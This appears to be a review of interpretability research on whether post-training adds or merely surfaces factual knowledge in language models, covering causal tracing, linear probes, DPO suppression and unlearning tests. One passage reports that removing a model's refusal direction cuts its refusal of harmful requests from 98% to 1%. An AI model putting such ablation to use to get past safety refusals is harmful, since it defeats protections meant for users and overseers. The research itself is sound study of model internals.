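Suppose the model normally answers FALSE about Seattle, but answers TRUE when its layer 10 state at the "Seattle" token is replaced with the corresponding state from the Paris run. That state must have carried the information the answer depended on. Repeating this for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs of statements, shows where in the model this information affects the answer.

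A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one hidden state as input. Du and colleagues built theirs by averaging the hidden states at the end of true statements and subtracting the average for false ones, which gives a direction *t*. For a new statement with hidden state *h*, the probe estimates the probability that it is true as σ(h · t), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. To make sure the probe had not just learned about cities, they computed *t* from statements on other topics, such as inventors and animals, before testing it on cities.

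Causal tracing shows that the model uses the information in a hidden state, because changing the state changes the answer, while a probe shows only that the information is present.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions, Meta's Instruct model and the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. In all three models, the most important hidden states were at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. Across six sets of statements, the base model's map of hidden-state importance correlated with the Instruct model's at 0.981 to 0.997 and with the SFT model's at 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral-7B gave similar results.

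These statements were on general topics that fine-tuning may not have covered, so the researchers extracted another 55 pairs from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. The base and SFT maps for these facts had a correlation of 0.997.

Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between models. A state taken from the base model as it processed a true statement almost always changed the post-trained model's answer as one of that model's own states would. States moved from the post-trained model to the base model often did not have this effect. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones. But a new representation does not necessarily mean a new fact, because the post-trained model could encode the same location of Paris in a form that the base model's later layers have never processed.

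The probes transferred well between models. The table shows how often they classified statements correctly.

| Statements about | Base model, its own probe | Instruct model, its own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Mixed facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

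Adding the direction *t* to a hidden state pushes the model toward answering TRUE, and subtracting it pushes the model toward answering FALSE. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction did this about as well as the Instruct model's own direction.

Post-training changed how the model represents a reason to refuse far more than how it represents truth. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. The harmful requests were for things such as instructions for making explosives, so the result doesn't show how a model comes to decline a factual question it could answer.

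They also looked for the reason post-trained models often give their preferred answers higher probabilities than base models do. One candidate was a small group of "entropy neurons", which make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. A change in these neurons could make rare correct answers disappear from repeated samples without changing the most probable next token. But the base and post-trained models largely shared the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the difference in confidence must have another cause.

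### How a model could learn facts without changing the map

Du and colleagues' maps are good evidence that post-training does not move factual processing to another part of the network, but weak evidence about whether it adds facts. Each map averages as many as several hundred pairs of statements. The researchers then rescaled each map by its own lowest and highest values, sorted the results into 20 bins and set the lower ten bins to zero.

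Suppose a base model has stored half of the facts in a set, and post-training teaches it the other half in the same layers. Replacing a hidden state should make little difference for a fact the model lacks, so learning the missing half would double the average effect of a replacement everywhere on the map. The rescaling would remove that difference, and the two maps would have a correlation of 1 even though the model knew twice as many of the facts after post-training. If it had learned only two facts in a set of 238, the average would change by less than 1% of the range, well below the width of one bin.

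Some of the agreement also follows from the method. In the earliest layers, the hidden state at "Seattle" represents little more than the word itself. Replacing it with the state for "Paris" is almost the same as changing the word in the sentence, so it will affect the output of any model that can judge the two statements, regardless of when the model learned where Paris is.

The facts from the fine-tuning data do not fully solve this problem. Some may be common knowledge, which the base model had probably stored already. If the base model lacked a fact, replacing hidden states would rarely correct its answer, so the map for that fact should look quite different from the map for a fact it had stored. The correlation of 0.997 suggests that the base model could already judge most of these statements. A stricter test would use facts that appear only in the fine-tuning data, such as invented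 birthdays, and trace them one by one.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of preference optimization. Meta trained its Instruct model in several stages, and Du and colleagues had no checkpoints from between them. The Tülu 3 SFT model is a separate model trained from the same base, not an intermediate version of Meta's.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with its post-trained versions has the same limitation. They gave each model 100 questions about medical codes, such as what code 87.15 means, and separately gave it 100 statements that answer them, such as that 87.15 is a contrast radiogram of sinus. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's hidden state and the post-trained model's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

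| Compared with the base model | Questions | Statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 0.808 | 0.892 |

The models' internal processing changed more for questions than for statements, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that post-training alters how a model processes a question but not its factual knowledge. The difference is small for the Instruct version. More importantly, the statement already contains the fact, so two models can process "87.15 is a contrast radiogram of sinus" in nearly the same way even if only one of them could have supplied the description.

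### Checkpoints from before and after the preference stage

Laubrock came closer to isolating preference optimization by using models with a published checkpoint for each training stage, including OLMo 2 and Apertus, an open Swiss model. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The answer depends on the text in the prompt, so the task tests how a model uses information rather than whether it has stored a fact. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is 0 if they do not distinguish the two kinds of text and negative if they tend to reverse them.

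Nearly all of the change in d′ came from SFT, with some exceptions. On summaries of textbook chapters, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT, then was −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus went from 0.43 to −0.04 with SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through three more stages. One exception was the Instruct version of OLMo 3, whose d′ on short chat messages was −0.09 after SFT and fell to −0.30 only with DPO.

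Linear probes could separate the human texts from the AI texts in every model, even though the models' answers did not reflect this information. In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles to 20,000 ordinary fine-tuning conversations. The resulting model judged newspaper and textbook passages better but swapped the labels for human and AI chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore change how a model uses the information it represents, improving its judgments of one kind of text while worsening those of another.

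Laubrock's other main task is closer to factual knowledge. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including the base models, but several base models did not reliably distinguish them in their own answers. Post-training corrected this. Laubrock swapped hidden states between checkpoints to locate the change. From the middle layers on, it was in the states for the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, rather than in the states for the statement itself.

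From the answers alone, someone might have concluded that post-training had taught these models where Bokaro is. The result may also help explain why Du and colleagues' probe for cities was right 81% of the time on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model. Laubrock tested other models and trained probes on the same kind of statement, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if base models generally encode such facts this well, the Instruct model probably represents the truth of the same facts more clearly, rather than having learned the locations of more cities.

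### Right answers that a model ranks first but does not write

Judging a statement is easier than recalling a fact, because the statement supplies the answer. *Inside-Out* links the two by measuring a model's knowledge as a ranking. Gekhman and colleagues collected up to 1,000 different answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For a given way of scoring answers, they defined

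**K = the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher**

For the Volvo B58 bus, the model's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability that the model replied "True" when asked whether each answer was true put 5 in the right order, and the classifier trained on hidden states got all 8. Across all three models and every type of question, the classifier measured the most knowledge, followed by asking the model to check an answer, and then by its probability of writing the answer.

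This adds to the evidence from repeated sampling, which showed that trained models often recall facts the untrained model could already produce occasionally. For 56% of the questions, however, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the classifier ranked it first for about a sixth of these questions, or 9% of all questions. Random ranking would do as well only if the samples contained about five different wrong answers per question, and 1,000 samples probably contain many more.

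Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier scored highest gave an accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When the right answer was always among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%. This gain of about 8 points comes from facts that the models could recognize internally but almost never generated. On-policy reinforcement learning could get the models to produce these facts only indirectly, by improving recall in general, but training on a preference pair containing the right answer could do so directly. DPO on such a pair would then appear to have taught the model a new fact.

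All three models had been through post-training, so *Inside-Out* does not show whether post-training widened or narrowed the gap between what they encode and what they write. Repeating the measurements on a base model and its SFT and DPO checkpoints would help. If DPO raised K for the written answers but not for the classifier, it would have improved access to stored facts. If it raised K for both, the model might have stored more facts, or its hidden states might just have become easier to classify.

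### Whether lowering an answer erases the fact

Preference optimization makes some answers less likely, whether intentionally or by accident. If a model stops stating a fact as a result, the fact may be gone from its weights, or it may still be stored there.

The best-known study of this question concerns toxic language rather than facts. In a 2024 case study of DPO, Lee and colleagues looked inside a model that had learned to avoid toxic text. According to Du and colleagues, the model had learned offsets, distributed across the network, that bypass the vectors promoting toxic words, and DPO had left those vectors in place.

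A simplified example shows how a bypass can work. One unit in a feed-forward layer adds the following to the model's computation:

**output = max(0, k · h) × v**

Here *h* is the incoming hidden state, *k* is the pattern the unit responds to, and *v* is a vector that promotes certain words. If k · h is 2, the unit adds 2*v*. Suppose training changes earlier layers slightly, so that *h* shifts by δ, with k · δ = −3. The product is now −1, so the unit adds nothing and the words become less likely, even though *k* and *v* have not changed. Any later change that cancels δ will make the words more likely again.

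If DPO made "October 2" less likely in this way, Anya's birthday would still be stored but no longer accessible. The DPO loss gives some reason to expect this, because it depends only on the probabilities of the answers and doesn't reward a model for erasing the stored information that produced an answer it no longer gives.

Lee and colleagues' result shows that DPO can suppress toxic language without erasing it, but not how often it does the same with individual facts, such as a person's birthday. Toxic answers have a lot in common, so one shift can bypass many of them at once. To make one person's birthday less likely without affecting anyone else's, training may have to alter the association between that name and that date.

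Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous or private information, has developed a way to test whether facts were removed or only suppressed. After the unlearning, researchers briefly retrain the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten and test it on the others. If the model starts to state those other facts again, they must have survived in the weights, because the retraining did not supply them. In many such tests, much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge has come back, so a model's failure to state a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone. Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch worked on the same principle. Training on some people's details restored the model's recall of other people's details.

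A good test also needs a comparison model that never learned the facts but gets the same retraining, because a model can guess or infer some answers. Facts that return after retraining were still stored, but failing to recover them doesn't show that they are gone, since a different kind of retraining might bring them back.

The same method could settle some open questions about preference optimization. Plain DPO sharply lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on recently learned facts, but the model may have either lost those facts or kept them without being able to produce them. Briefly retraining the model on half of the facts and testing it on the other half would help show which. The method would also help explain why Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 20.7% on PopQA after DPO and 14.1% after reinforcement learning. If brief training on other questions brought the score back to about 20%, the missing answers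 were still in the weights after reinforcement learning.
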